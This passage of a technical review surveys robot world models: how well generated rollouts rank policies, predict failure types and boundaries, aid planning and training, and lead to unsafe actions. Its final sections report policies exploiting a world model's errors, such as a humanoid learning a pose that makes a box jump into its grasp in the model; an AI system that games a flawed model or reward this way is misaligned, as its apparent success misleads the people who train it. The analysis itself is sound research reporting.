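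Other developers report somewhat lower correlations, with 0.877 for PlayWorld, a world model that learned from robots playing with objects on their own, and 0.95 for Runway's model. With so few policies, small differences between these correlations mean little. By a standard approximation, the 95% range for *RoboWorld*'s correlation runs from 0.94 to 0.998, and for HF-WM's from 0.85 to 0.998. A high correlation is also easier to get when the policies' success rates vary widely, since it takes little accuracy to tell a policy that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time.

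Google DeepMind's study of its Veo-based simulator has one of the broadest comparisons with real-world tests, covering eight checkpoints of the company's Gemini Robotics policies, five tasks for a two-armed robot and more than 1,600 real trials. An image-editing tool changed starting scenes by adding unfamiliar objects, distracting clutter or new backgrounds. The simulator predicted which policies would do better in both the ordinary and the edited scenes, and which kinds of change would hurt performance most.

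Google DeepMind also used edited scenes to look for unsafe behaviour. A developer can, for example, add a person's hand beside the cup and watch whether the policy still reaches for it, without putting anyone at risk. This is useful when a generated video shows the robot hitting the hand, because the developer then has a specific scenario to recreate with a dummy hand. Videos that show no collision are much weaker evidence of safety, because the world model may have seen few collisions in training and may not generate them reliably.

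### Successes that never happened

Some existing world models share the bias of the model in the invented table. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted how often two world models, Ctrl-World and the paper's own DreamTrue, showed a success when the original trial had failed. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin: striking a block with a hammer, handing over a block and placing a pair of shoes. They succeeded in 96 of 240 trials and failed in 144. Both world models then received the starting images and recorded actions from these trials. People who did not know which model had made each video judged the outcome.

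| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Mean error (points) | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| Bias (points) | +5.4 | +0.4 |
| Pearson's r | 0.860 | 0.964 |

Ctrl-World's videos showed 109 successes, but the real robot failed in 26 of those trials, nearly a quarter. DreamTrue's videos showed 97 successes, of which 12 were false. They also showed 11 false failures, so DreamTrue was wrong about 23 of 240 trials, or nearly 10%. Its bias is close to zero because the two kinds of error almost cancel out, leaving a difference of one trial. The mean error is higher than the bias because it is calculated separately for 24 combinations of task, policy and setting, then averaged. Each combination has only ten trials, so fewer errors cancel out.

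DreamTrue's training addresses the same shortage of failures that MiraBench blames for optimism bias. It has a step called counterfactual post-training, although it doesn't reconstruct what would have happened in a particular episode:

1. A program takes a recorded movement and shifts its end point, so that the gripper may miss the object.
2. The world model generates several videos of the altered movement.
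3. A vision-language model, trained on videos that people had labelled, estimates the probability of visible defects in the robot, the object and their interaction.
4. Reinforcement learning makes videos with fewer defects more likely.

No recording of the altered movement is needed, because some mistakes, such as a cup that rises without being gripped, are visible without one. In a test with 160 altered movements of the AgiBot robot, human reviewers found interaction defects in 48% of videos before this training and 6% afterwards. GE-Sim 2.0, an earlier open model, had them in 7.5%, only two more videos than DreamTrue.

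It is less certain that the extra training caused the drop in invented successes, because the test with four policies compared the finished DreamTrue with Ctrl-World, which differs in many other ways, and did not include DreamTrue before that training. The reward also can't correct every error. If the gripper would really have caught the cup but the video shows it slipping out, the video is wrong about the outcome but contains nothing implausible, so the reward has no basis for penalizing it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when the gripper hides the object, the method can reward an interaction that only looks right.

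Tu and colleagues trained HF-WM in a similar way. When they rewarded only physical plausibility, the model tended to produce scenes in which almost nothing moved, or movements that contradicted the commanded actions, so they had to add a second reward for following those actions. With both rewards, the model's error in following actions was about the same on 100 failed real trials as on 100 successful ones. The error of OSCAR, whose way of drawing actions they borrowed, was 60% higher on the failed trials than on the successful ones.

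### Reasons, stages and boundaries of failure

Even if a world model gets the number of failures right, it may get the kinds of failure wrong. Suppose a real robot drops the cup in 30% of trials and reaches for the wrong object in 10%, while the world model shows the reverse. Both give a success rate of 60%, but an engineer who trusts the model will work on object recognition when most of the real failures come from the grip.

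*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for detecting such errors. It runs policies in closed loop on three platforms: LIBERO, with a simulated single arm; RoboTwin, with two simulated arms; and a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which sweeps up rubbish and puts clothes in a basket. The reference data are 6,900 trials, 50 for each combination of task and policy. The benchmark tests seven world models on RoboTwin and six of them on the other two platforms. Each model had 60,000 steps of extra training on expert recordings from the relevant platform.

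Two vision-language models judged the outcomes of the generated videos, and an expert settled their disagreements. Two other annotators labelled the cause and stage of every failure and agreed 92% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also ran the simulators a second time and scored the repeat as if it were a world model, to measure how much results vary by chance.

**Failure reason.** A planning failure means that the robot chose the wrong object, goal or order of steps. An execution failure means that it tried the right thing and botched it. If f is the share of all trials that end in a given type of failure, the *type frequency error* is

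TFE = ½ · ( |f_real − f_model| for planning + |f_real − f_model| for execution )

"Real" here means the reference, which is a simulator on two of the platforms. In the cup example, TFE is ½ · (20 + 20) = 20 points, even though the success rates are identical.

The benchmark divides each task into stages such as reach, grasp, transfer and place, and compares the percentage of trials that fail at each stage on the real robot and in the world model. The *stage frequency error* (SFE) is the sum of the absolute differences, so it can reach 200 points. If the real robot fails in 30% of trials while grasping and 10% while placing, and the model predicts 10% and 30%, SFE is 40 points.

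Zhang and colleagues also check whether the policies that fail more often for a given reason or at a given stage on the reference platform do so in the world model. The table gives the main results on RoboTwin. Both correlations are calculated across five policies on each task and then averaged over 20 tasks.

| | Correlation of success rates | TFE (points) | SFE (points) | Correlation of failure stages |
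|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, repeated | 0.942 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 15.9 | 65.5 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | 18.4 | 72.1 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 17.1 | 63.3 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | 21.1 | 78.3 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 23.6 | 75.1 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | −0.083 | 33.5 | 81.7 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | 22.4 | 66.7 | −0.123 |

The last column is close to zero for every model, including DW05, which is clearly the best at predicting success. In one task, a robot has to arrange three blocks by size. With the policy FastWAM, 66% of simulator trials failed while the robot was grasping the small block and 16% while it was placing a block. In DreamDojo's videos, these figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer relying on the videos would conclude that the robot needs to place blocks more carefully, even though its main problem is grasping the small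 one.

Even the best correlation in the first column, 0.597, is far below the 0.98 or 0.99 in the favourable studies. Ctrl-World scored 0.860 in Li and colleagues' test and 0.173 here, although both tests used the same simulator. Part of the difference is that Li and colleagues replayed actions, while Zhang and colleagues let the policy react to the generated images. Li and colleagues also pooled results from different tasks, which raises a model's score if it reproduces the differences in difficulty between tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task, which is the comparison that matters to a company that wants its robot to do one job. Chance explains little of the gap, since the repeated simulator runs reached a correlation of 0.942.

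Some features of the benchmark may make the world models look worse than they are. The policies saw a single camera image, with any wrist-camera input left blank, whereas *RoboWorld* used three views. A wrist camera often gives the clearest view of a grasp. The results also depend on the software that connects each model to each robot. For example, most of the models calculate the robot's joint readings from its commands, which assumes that nothing blocked the arm. Zhang and colleagues did rule out the time limit as an explanation. They gave 3,500 failed rollouts more time, and only 17 went on to succeed.

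**Failure boundary.** A policy that works perfectly can stop working after a small change in the scene. In one RoboTwin task, moving a cup another four centimetres cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. To find such boundaries, Zhang and colleagues changed the position, orientation or size of one object step by step in the two simulators. They kept 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions per simulator in which the success rate differed by at least 30 points over ten trials each, then measured the difference again with new trials. For each pair, Δ is the difference in success rate between the two conditions. The scores are

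order accuracy = share of pairs in which Δ_real and Δ_model have the same sign

gap error = average of |Δ_real − Δ_model|

On RoboTwin, the best model for each kind of change correctly predicted the direction in which the success rate would move for 69% of position pairs, 59% of orientation pairs and 76% of size pairs. Repeated simulator runs matched the direction for 95–100% of pairs. The models' smallest errors in predicting the difference in success rate were 46, 49 and 50 percentage points, compared with at most 2 for the repeated runs. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced the success rate of the policy LingBot-VLA-v2 from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

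In 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model understated the change in success rate. The comparisons are not independent, because the seven models share the same 60 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also chose the pairs for their large changes, and a prediction can't overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. The percentage therefore doesn't prove that world models understate small changes. But the gap errors show that the misses are very large near a boundary, where a developer most needs a warning.

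Most of the errors on LIBERO are invented failures, unlike DreamTrue's invented successes. When a book was turned from 40 to 50 degrees, the actual success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while DreamDojo, DW05 and GE-Sim predicted 0% in both positions. In a task with a soup can and a sauce can, DreamDojo showed the robot failing at the first grasp in 98–100% of trials, compared with 18–36% in the simulator. Order accuracy never exceeded 17.5% for any model or kind of change. A model that predicts failure for nearly every policy in every position won't make a bad policy look good, but it doesn't help determine what a policy can do.

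On the real G1, the type errors were smaller for most models, from 9 to 24 points, and the stage errors ranged from 34 to 83. The best model varied by task. A2World best predicted which policy versions tended to fail in which way when sweeping (a correlation of 0.51), but its correlation for the clothes task was −0.21. These results are the least certain in the benchmark because they cover only two tasks, with four policy versions per task, and have no repeated runs as a baseline. They also include no boundary tests, so it is unknown how well these models predict the effect of moving a real cup a few centimetres.

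### What the tests can decide

The evidence supports using world models to rank policies that differ widely, when the ranking is averaged over many scenes. *RoboWorld* and Google DeepMind both found this by comparing closed-loop tests in a world model with tests on real robots. The same ranking may not hold for each task, since *WorldFailBench* found low correlations within tasks. A developer who cares about one task should first compare a few policies on that task, both in the model and on the robot.

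Choosing a checkpoint is harder, because checkpoints from late in a training run may differ by only a few points in success rate. PrimeSim's estimates, among the best available, were off by up to 7 points, so it could easily rank two checkpoints with real success rates of 80% and 83% in the wrong order. Engineers can use a world model to eliminate the weak candidates and real trials to choose between the last two or three. Current models are too unreliable for an engineer to diagnose why a policy fails from the videos without checking them against real failures.

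Approving a robot for release based on generated trials would be a mistake, because approval depends on absolute success rates and rare failures, and a world model's own errors can outnumber the failures of a good policy. Suppose a model makes mistakes at DreamTrue's rates, showing 8.3% of failures as successes and 11.5% of successes as failures. A policy that really fails 5% of the time will appear to fail 15.5% of the time, and one that fails 1% of the time will appear to fail 12.3% of the time. The first policy fails five times as often as the second, but its apparent failure rate is only about a quarter higher, and most of the failures in the videos are the model's errors. Generating more videos would reduce the random error in these rates but not the bias.

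Generated trials can still reduce the number of real trials needed. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 300 generated trials. The developer also runs 50 real trials and repeats each in the model from the same starting image. In four of these pairs the policy succeeds only in the model, and in one it succeeds only on the real robot. The model therefore overestimates the success rate by three net successes out of 50, or 6 points, and the corrected estimate is 64%. Its standard error is about 5 points, compared with 7 for the 50 real trials alone. The correction applies only to scenes like those in the 50 pairs. It would not reveal, for example, that the policy fails when a cup is placed four centimetres further away.

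## Do world models make robots better at their tasks?

World models have raised success rates when robots use them to plan, to practise or to control their movements directly, though most of the evidence comes from simulation. The evidence suggests that training on video helps a robot more reliably than predicting future events while it works.

### Planning with predicted futures

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, built a platform that tests different world models in the same planning loop:

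1. A proposal policy looks at the current observation oₜ and the goal g, and samples M candidate action sequences A.
2. A converter turns each sequence into whatever the world model accepts, such as a text description, a camera path or motor commands.
3. The world model predicts a video O for each sequence.
4. A scoring program S picks the best candidate: m* = argmaxₘ S(Aₘ, Oₘ | oₜ, g).
5. The robot carries out the chosen actions, observes the result and starts again.

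Suppose a robot's candidate actions are to push a cup 2, 5 or 8 cm, and the predicted videos show the cup short of the target, on the target and on the floor, respectively. The robot should choose the 5 cm push, but it can choose badly if a video is wrong or if the scorer gives a correct video the wrong score.

The platform has four simulated tasks for an agent: identifying a partly hidden object, finding the spot where a photograph was taken, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm.

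| Task | Base policy | Base policy alone | With the best open world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object (%) | Vision-language model | 50.3 | 62.6 |
| Find a location (%) | Vision-language model | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| Answer questions (score) | Vision-language model | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Move objects (%) | Vision-language model | 44.5 | 46.5 |
| Move objects (%) | 3D diffusion policy | 24.0 | 44.7 |

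The gains are clear for recognition and navigation, where the world model mostly has to predict how a view changes as the camera moves. In tasks that require moving objects, the vision-language model gains two percentage points, or four more successes in 200 episodes. The diffusion policy gains far more, but only enough to match the vision-language model working alone. Each figure in the last column is the best result from several models, which inflates the small gains.

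Zhang and colleagues conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality. Training the video generator Wan2.1 on paired actions and observations raised recognition from 58.3% to 62.6% and navigation from 38.2% to 45.1%. Across models, success rose with controllability, which they measure as the similarity between the predicted and true views (1 − LPIPS). Accurate images also score higher on this measure, so it doesn't fully separate control from visual quality.

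They also conclude that more action data helps more than a better video generator. Stable Video Diffusion, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 61.0% on recognition after training on action data, while the much larger Wan2.2 reached 59.5% without that training. But the closed generator Runway Gen-4 had the best result in that comparison, 64.8%, with text prompts and no extra training, so a better generator can also help a lot.

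The variety of actions in the training data probably matters too. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) restored saved simulator states and tried alternative movements from each, including ones that failed. They then compared a model's prediction with the true outcome of its action and 15 other outcomes from the same state. The prediction was closest to the true outcome 21% of the time for a model trained on successful demonstrations, and 71% of the time for a model trained on the alternative movements. The second model had about 30 times as much data, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

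The third conclusion is that more rollouts help. Raising the average number of rollouts per episode from 3 to 11 increased Stable Video Diffusion's success rate on recognition from 53.4% to 61.0%. The base policy alone was not given a comparable increase in computation, so the experiment does not show that rollouts are the best use of extra computation.

### When the robot cannot tell which future is better

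A world-action model can generate several actions, each with its own predicted video, and then choose one. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (*Beyond Visual Quality*, 2026) measured how much this could help Cosmos Policy in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks. They saved 48 decision points from four tasks and generated 16 candidate actions at each. For each candidate, they restored the simulator to the decision point, executed the start of the candidate, and let the same policy finish the task.

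| Way of choosing | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 68.9 |
| Cosmos Policy's own value estimate | 66.7 |
| Vision-language model judging progress | 66.7 |
| Similarity to the current image | 68.8 |
| With knowledge of the real outcomes | 79.2 |

So better choices were available, but none of the three scores found them. At 42 of the 48 decision points, the candidates either all succeeded or all failed, and the choice made no difference. If q is the share of candidates that succeed at a decision point, the most that perfect selection can add to random choice is

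H = (1/N) · Σ (1 − q), summed over the decision points with both outcomes

At those six points, q averaged 17.7%, so H = 6 · 0.823 / 48 ≈ 10.3 percentage points, the gap between 68.9% and 79.2%. Picking candidates with more varied movements did not raise this ceiling; two very different reaches for a cup can both miss it.

In ordinary closed-loop runs on 24 tasks, using the model's value estimate to choose among four candidates gave 66.8% success, compared with 65.9% for a single candidate. The difference is 0.9 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.5 to +3.2. *Cosmos Policy* reported a larger gain from planning on two difficult real-world tasks, which may contain more decisions where the choice of candidate matters.

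Accurate video predictions would help robots act. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that takes a video of the future and outputs the actions to bring it about. The program succeeded in 66% of attempts to adjust a bottle when given the true future frames, 32% when given no future frames, and 33% when given the frames in scrambled order.

### Generating training data

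*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six world models as sources of training data. After fine-tuning on recordings from the RoboTwin simulator, each model generated 25 videos of a task. An inverse-dynamics network inferred the robot's actions from the videos, and the VLA π0.5 trained on the videos and actions together. Each trained policy then attempted each task 100 times in the simulator.

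| Training data for π0.5 | Adjust bottle (%) | Click bell (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 2 | 5 |
| Recorded demonstrations | 77 | 66 |
| Generated by WoW | 45 | 71 |
| Generated by RoboMaster | 7 | 68 |
| Generated by Vidar | 13 | 53 |
| Generated by Wan2.2 | 15 | 41 |
| Generated by TesserAct | 1 | 35 |
| Generated by Genie Envisioner | 7 | 21 |

Policies trained on generated data can press a bell about as well as policies trained on recorded demonstrations. Data from WoW and RoboMaster gave slightly better results than the recordings, but the difference is small enough to be chance. For the bottle, which the robot has to grasp and turn, even the best generated data gave much worse results than the recordings. The test is harsher than normal practice because the generated videos replaced the real recordings, whereas developers usually combine the two.

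The results were worse on a real two-armed robot. Jin and colleagues trained policies on data from six world models, four of which also appear in the table above. Three of the six policies never succeeded at pouring water or wiping a table. The best, trained on data from Vidar, poured water in 40% of attempts but never wiped the table.

Xiaomi-Robotics-U0 reports a much more favourable result, with generated data raising success on unfamiliar real-world tasks from 36.9% to 63.2%. Neither version of WorldArena tested that system, so their results don't confirm or contradict the gain, but they do show that a large gain with one model and one set of tasks may not carry over to others.

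### Practising inside the model

Jin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train policies inside seven world models. They first trained each world model and a separate reward model on simulator recordings, then froze both. After training the policies, they tested them on the task in the RoboTwin simulator. The table gives results for the reward model that worked best overall, a small visual classifier.

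| Where the policy practised | Click bell (%) | Adjust bottle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 43.8 | 55.1 |
| iVideoGPT (weakest world model) | 52.5 | 56.3 |
| WoVR | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Ctrl-World | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| The simulator itself | 87.3 | 78.9 |

The best world model for each task produced about 72% of the simulator's gain on the bell task and 66% on the bottle task. All 42 combinations of world model, task and reward improved the policy. However, each combination ran with only one random seed, and each score is the highest the policy reached during training, so a developer who has to stop training at a fixed point should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

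The evidence from real robots is thin. In a trial of lifting a bottle, the policy's average progress through the stages of the task rose from 10% to 25% after practice in WoVR and to 30% after practice in Ctrl-World. Jin and colleagues ran only 10 to 20 trials per condition in their physical tests, and the progress measure includes partial credit for unfinished attempts. The result is promising for the method, but the policy was still far from lifting bottles reliably.

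### Does a better-looking model make a more useful one?

The first WorldArena rates videos on 16 measures, covering visual quality, motion, consistency, physics, 3D accuracy and controllability, and averages them into a single score. It also tests world models as data generators, as planners and as replacements for a simulator when testing policies. Shang and colleagues applied the video measures to 14 models, and 70 people rated 3,500 of the videos.

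The video score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with usefulness for generating data, and 0.360 with usefulness for planning. The last two figures are very uncertain because the published comparisons for those uses cover only six models each. With so few models, a correlation of 0.36 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. It would still be unwise to choose a planner by how good its videos look.

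Some of the 16 measures also have misleading names. "Action following" measures how much a model's videos change when the instruction changes, not whether those changes are correct. Ctrl-World scores near the bottom on it (0.021), although it reproduces the arm's path more accurately than any other model (0.477). Google's Veo 3.1 produces some of the best-looking images but scores 0.123 for the arm's path. This comparison is a little unfair, because Shang and colleagues could fine-tune only models with available training code.

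The second version adds touch, practice inside the model and real robots. A camera can't easily show how hard a gripper is squeezing. In a small test, adding touch sensors raised the world-action model Fast-WAM's success rate at picking up a potato chip from 15% to 45%, probably from 3 successes in 20 attempts to 9.

Success in the simulator poorly predicted success on the real robot. As a planner, CogVideoX succeeded in 8% and 16% of attempts at two simulated tasks. On the real robot, it wiped a table in 50% of attempts but never poured water. GigaWorld did about as well in simulation but failed every real attempt. The tasks differed between platforms and the real trials were few, so these results are stronger evidence of the risk of relying on a simulator ranking than of which model is best.

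### Which details should the model keep?

A world model's encoder determines what information the model's predictions can contain. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of encoder. Reconstruction encoders, such as those in most video generators, learn to compress an image so that a decoder can redraw it. Semantic encoders learn features that describe what is in the image, such as objects and their layout.

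The researchers trained a separate world model for each encoder, using the same prediction network, training schedule and set of about 60,000 demonstrations from a real robot arm. To test planning, they gave each model the start and end of a real movement and searched for actions that would lead from one to the other. The search samples many action sequences, keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the end of the real movement, and then samples new sequences similar to the ones it kept.

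| Encoder | Type | Action error over four steps | Success of a policy inside the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos | Reconstruction | 0.661 | 24.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 VAE | Reconstruction | 0.612 | 16.9 |
| VA-VAE | Reconstruction | 0.543 | 17.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | Semantic | 0.523 | 32.5 |
| Web-DINO | Semantic | 0.474 | 21.2 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Semantic | 0.424 | 34.4 |

The action errors are good evidence for semantic features because they are measured against the robot's recorded movement. The success rates are much weaker evidence. Vision-language models judged success from generated videos, and Nilaksh and colleagues treat a higher rate as better without comparing it with the same policy's success on the real robot. A world model that shows policies succeeding more often than they really do would therefore score well.

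Enlarging the prediction network let the Stable Diffusion encoder match the semantic encoders on image quality and narrowed its gap in policy success, but it still recovered single-step actions less accurately. Compressing the semantic features to 96 numbers per patch improved most of the image scores but raised V-JEPA 2.1's action error from 0.424 to 0.548. The reconstruction models sometimes invented or confused objects, while the semantic models tended to follow the task but get distances wrong, for example by not opening a drawer far enough.

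These results strengthen the case for planning in latent space. They also make the choice between images and abstract features less strict, because the semantic models in this experiment had decoders and could produce images as input for a policy.

### Direct control

RoboLab-120 is a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, such as placing one object in another, for policies that follow instructions in everyday language. The table shows selected entries from its leaderboard, which NVIDIA runs, as of 5 December 2026.

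| Policy | Type | All tasks (%) | Complex tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0 | 79.1 |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| Lakeside | "LWM" | 51.0 | 42.4 |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2 | 32.4 |
| Praxis-1 | WAM | 46.2 | 40.0 |
| FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 42.9 | 28.2 |
| Cosmic | Task-and-motion planner | 42.3 | 31.8 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano policy | WAM | 36.8 | 25.3 |
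| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0 | 13.5 |
| Cosmos 3 Edge policy | WAM | 22.9 | 11.8 |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 7.2 | 0.0 |

Runway correctly calls Praxis-1 the top world-action model on this leaderboard, and its announcement compares it with FLUX 3 Action, Cosmos 3 Nano and π0.5. On the full list, Praxis-1 ranks below two language-model agents, a VLA and Lakeside, whose label presumably stands for some kind of world model. Praxis-1 completed 555 of 1,200 episodes and BiMind completed 590. That difference is about one and a half standard errors, so their order could be due to chance, but AMP1's lead is too large to be chance.

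The entries differ in size, sensor inputs and training data as well as type. Praxis-1 has 27 billion parameters, BiMind 8 billion and Cosmic about 350 million. AMP1 and Cosmic receive depth measurements as well as colour images, while Praxis-1 doesn't receive depth measurements. The leaderboard can help a developer choose a policy, but because of these differences it can't show whether predicting video made any of the policies better.

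RoboArena tests policies in the real world, with open-ended instructions at several sites, and rates them using Elo, a scoring system borrowed from chess. NVIDIA reports that rankings on RoboLab, its simulated counterpart, correlate strongly with those scores. The RoboLab order is therefore less likely to be an artefact of simulation, at least for policies with results on both.

### Do robots need world models?

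Supporters of world-action models argue that video models give robots a better backbone than vision-language models do. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues that a vision-language model learns to describe a mug but not what happens to the mug when a gripper closes on it. A video model has had to predict such events, so it should need fewer demonstrations and cope better with unfamiliar scenes. *From Video to Action* (2026), from the robot maker 1X, makes a similar argument and adds that VLAs need tens of thousands of hours of costly robot data for tasks that people find simple. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) emphasises how much video is available, since people upload more video of everyday life each day than any laboratory could record with robots.

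All three companies build world-action models, but their strongest published evidence doesn't settle whether world models make robots better at their tasks. NVIDIA trained two policies from different versions of Cosmos 3, using the same recipe, data and compute. The policy that started from a version already trained on actions in several domains reached 36.8% on RoboLab, while the other reached 28.1%. This is good evidence for training on varied action data. NVIDIA attributes the difference to the architecture, but the experiment didn't test any VLAs.

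*OpenWAM* better tests which part of a world-action model accounts for its performance. Yu and colleagues built four versions with the same video backbone, robot data and training recipe, and tested them on the long tasks in the LIBERO simulator.

| How the model produces video and actions | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Video first, then actions based on it | 97.8 |
| Both, with no exchange between future video and actions | 97.0 |
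| Both together | 96.6 |
| Actions first, then video based on them | 95.4 |

A policy that acts without using predicted video does about as well as one that bases its actions on the video it predicts. The backbone's training mattered far more. The version that predicts video first scored 20.0% when starting from random weights, 68.4% when starting from the general video generator Wan2.2, and 97.8% after further training on thousands of hours of robot and human video. That last step also changed how the model attends to time, which may account for some of the gain. So learning to predict video can produce a good policy even if the robot never uses a prediction. However, both policies score close to the maximum, and harder tasks might reveal a benefit from predicting first.

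One argument for VLAs is that they already perform as well as systems built on world models. BiMind is slightly ahead of the best world-action model on RoboLab. In WorldArena, π0.5 trained on demonstrations completed 77% and 66% of attempts at two tasks, while the best world-model planners completed 20% and 35%. On LIBERO, Yu and colleagues list published averages of 97.1% for the VLA OpenVLA-OFT and 98.6% for their own best model. VLAs can also need less GPU memory. RoboLab lists about 70 GB for Praxis-1, 30 GB for BiMind and as little as 8 GB for π0.5.

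The language-model agent AMP1 scores 86% on RoboLab, far ahead of every VLA and world-action model. SenseNova-RoboRSI, another such agent, also beats them all with 57%. These results suggest that a language model's general reasoning can matter more than the choice between a VLA and a world-action model, at least in simulation. Prediction may still be useful, because an agent can call other models as tools, and tasks that need a quick reaction, such as to a slipping cup, may still favour a fast policy trained on physical interaction.

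None of these comparisons trains a VLA and a world-action model on the same robot data with the same amount of computation. Nilaksh and colleagues compare encoders, and Yu and colleagues compare ways of combining video and actions, each with data and training schedule held equal. A direct test would also have to count the computation used to pretrain each backbone, which is difficult because the VLA's was trained on text and images and the world-action model's on video. The claim that video prediction is a better foundation for robot control than language is therefore plausible but unproven.

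## How do a world model's errors lead a robot to act unsafely?

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, calls a world model's error *decision-critical* if it changes a choice that matters for safety, such as which of several plans looks safest. Many prediction errors do no harm. For example, a robot will probably drive the same route even if its world model gets the colour of a warehouse wall wrong.

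### From a lost obstacle to a collision

The survey divides a robot system into six stages. It also gives a hypothetical example in which a robot approaches an obstacle that it can't see. With some invented details, the error travels like this:

1. *Data and observations*: the robot's camera sees a low trolley in an aisle. The robot moves on, and a shelf hides the trolley.
2. *State and memory*: once the trolley is out of view, the world model's latent state keeps no trace of it.
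3. *Dynamics and imagination*: every rollout shows a clear aisle.
4. *Evaluation and planning*: the planner ranks the straight route at full speed first, because it is the fastest and its predicted risk of collision is zero.
5. *Action and control*: the robot drives at 1.5 m/s. The trolley reappears 0.8 m ahead, the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react, and its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second.
6. *Feedback and update*: the robot logs the episode, and its developer may later train on the log.

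The robot needs 1.5 · 0.3 + 1.5²/(2 · 2) ≈ 1.01 m to stop, so it hits the trolley at about 0.9 m/s. At 1 m/s it would have needed only 0.55 m. The error in the model's memory caused a collision only because of the robot's speed and the delay.

Other faults could lead to the same collision. If the camera never captured the trolley, the problem started with the observations. If the planner's scoring doesn't account for trolleys, the planner is at fault even when every prediction is right. Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information went wrong. This requires records of the predictions and plans as well as the outcome. Studies of real systems often lack these records. The survey found few direct tests of memory errors that lead to harm in operation, so the trolley collision is an inferred risk.

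The last stage, when the robot's logs are used for training, can make an error permanent. Suppose the planner commands the robot to drive on towards a trolley, and a separate safety system brakes in time. If the log pairs the command "drive on" with the outcome "no collision", a world model trained on that log learns that driving towards a trolley is harmless. To prevent this, the log has to record the action the robot actually carried out, which was braking.

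### Errors that stay after the prediction

A robot that consults a world model while it operates can correct an error when the next camera image arrives, but the correction may come too late, as it did for the trolley.

A policy trained inside a world model can learn the model's errors. The robot may then run the policy without the world model, and fixing the model doesn't correct the policy until the developer retrains it. If the developer uses the world model only for testing, its errors can lead them to approve an unsafe policy, because generated tests can miss real failures. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but false prediction makes an unsafe action look certified.

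### Why planners pick the model's mistakes

A planner that picks the best of many predicted futures tends to pick ones that are too optimistic, an effect researchers call *model exploitation*.

Suppose a planner must choose among ten pushes, each of which would leave a cup 3 cm from the edge of a table. The world model's predictions are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The planner picks the push with the largest predicted distance from the edge. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 cm, so the predicted distance for that push averages about 4.5 cm. With 100 candidates it averages about 5.5 cm, but the cup still ends up 3 cm from the edge.

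That mistake is harmless because the pushes are equally good. It becomes dangerous when the model is least accurate about the worst actions. Suppose nine familiar pushes would each leave the cup 3 cm from the edge, and their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. A fast, unfamiliar push would send the cup 1 cm past the edge, and its prediction has a standard deviation of 4 cm. The planner picks the fast push about 12% of the time. A more thorough search makes the robot much less safe here, because a planner that considers twenty different fast pushes with independent errors picks one of them about 92% of the time.

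*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where a world model rates one policy above another that is actually better. It proves that if the available policies include all small variations of some policy, a model can avoid such reversals only by ranking all the policies in their true order or by rating them all the same. This holds even if the developer considers only nearly optimal policies. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the reversal is large.

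The paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before large reversals become possible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's one-step probabilities. No two policies can be misranked by more than ε in both the model and reality if the effective horizon (roughly, how many future steps count) is at most

H = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the horizon H is 11 steps. Reducing the error δ tenfold, to 0.001, raises H only to about 33 steps, because errors compound over a rollout.

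Policies also exploit world model errors in robot training. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid learned to move its hand into a lifting pose, at which point the box in the predicted scene jumped into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and used recordings of the results to correct the model. This worked, but the robot had to act on the error first, which would be unacceptable for a task that could injure someone. *WoVR* (2026) also updates its world model as the policy changes, because a changing policy keeps reaching situations that the original data didn't cover.

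*PlayWorld* (2026) reports that some policies exploited the world model's errors by learning nonsensical actions that earned high rewards in the model, yet often still worked well on the real robot. This is probably because the false predictions had little influence on the movements that mattered in practice.

### Randomness and ignorance

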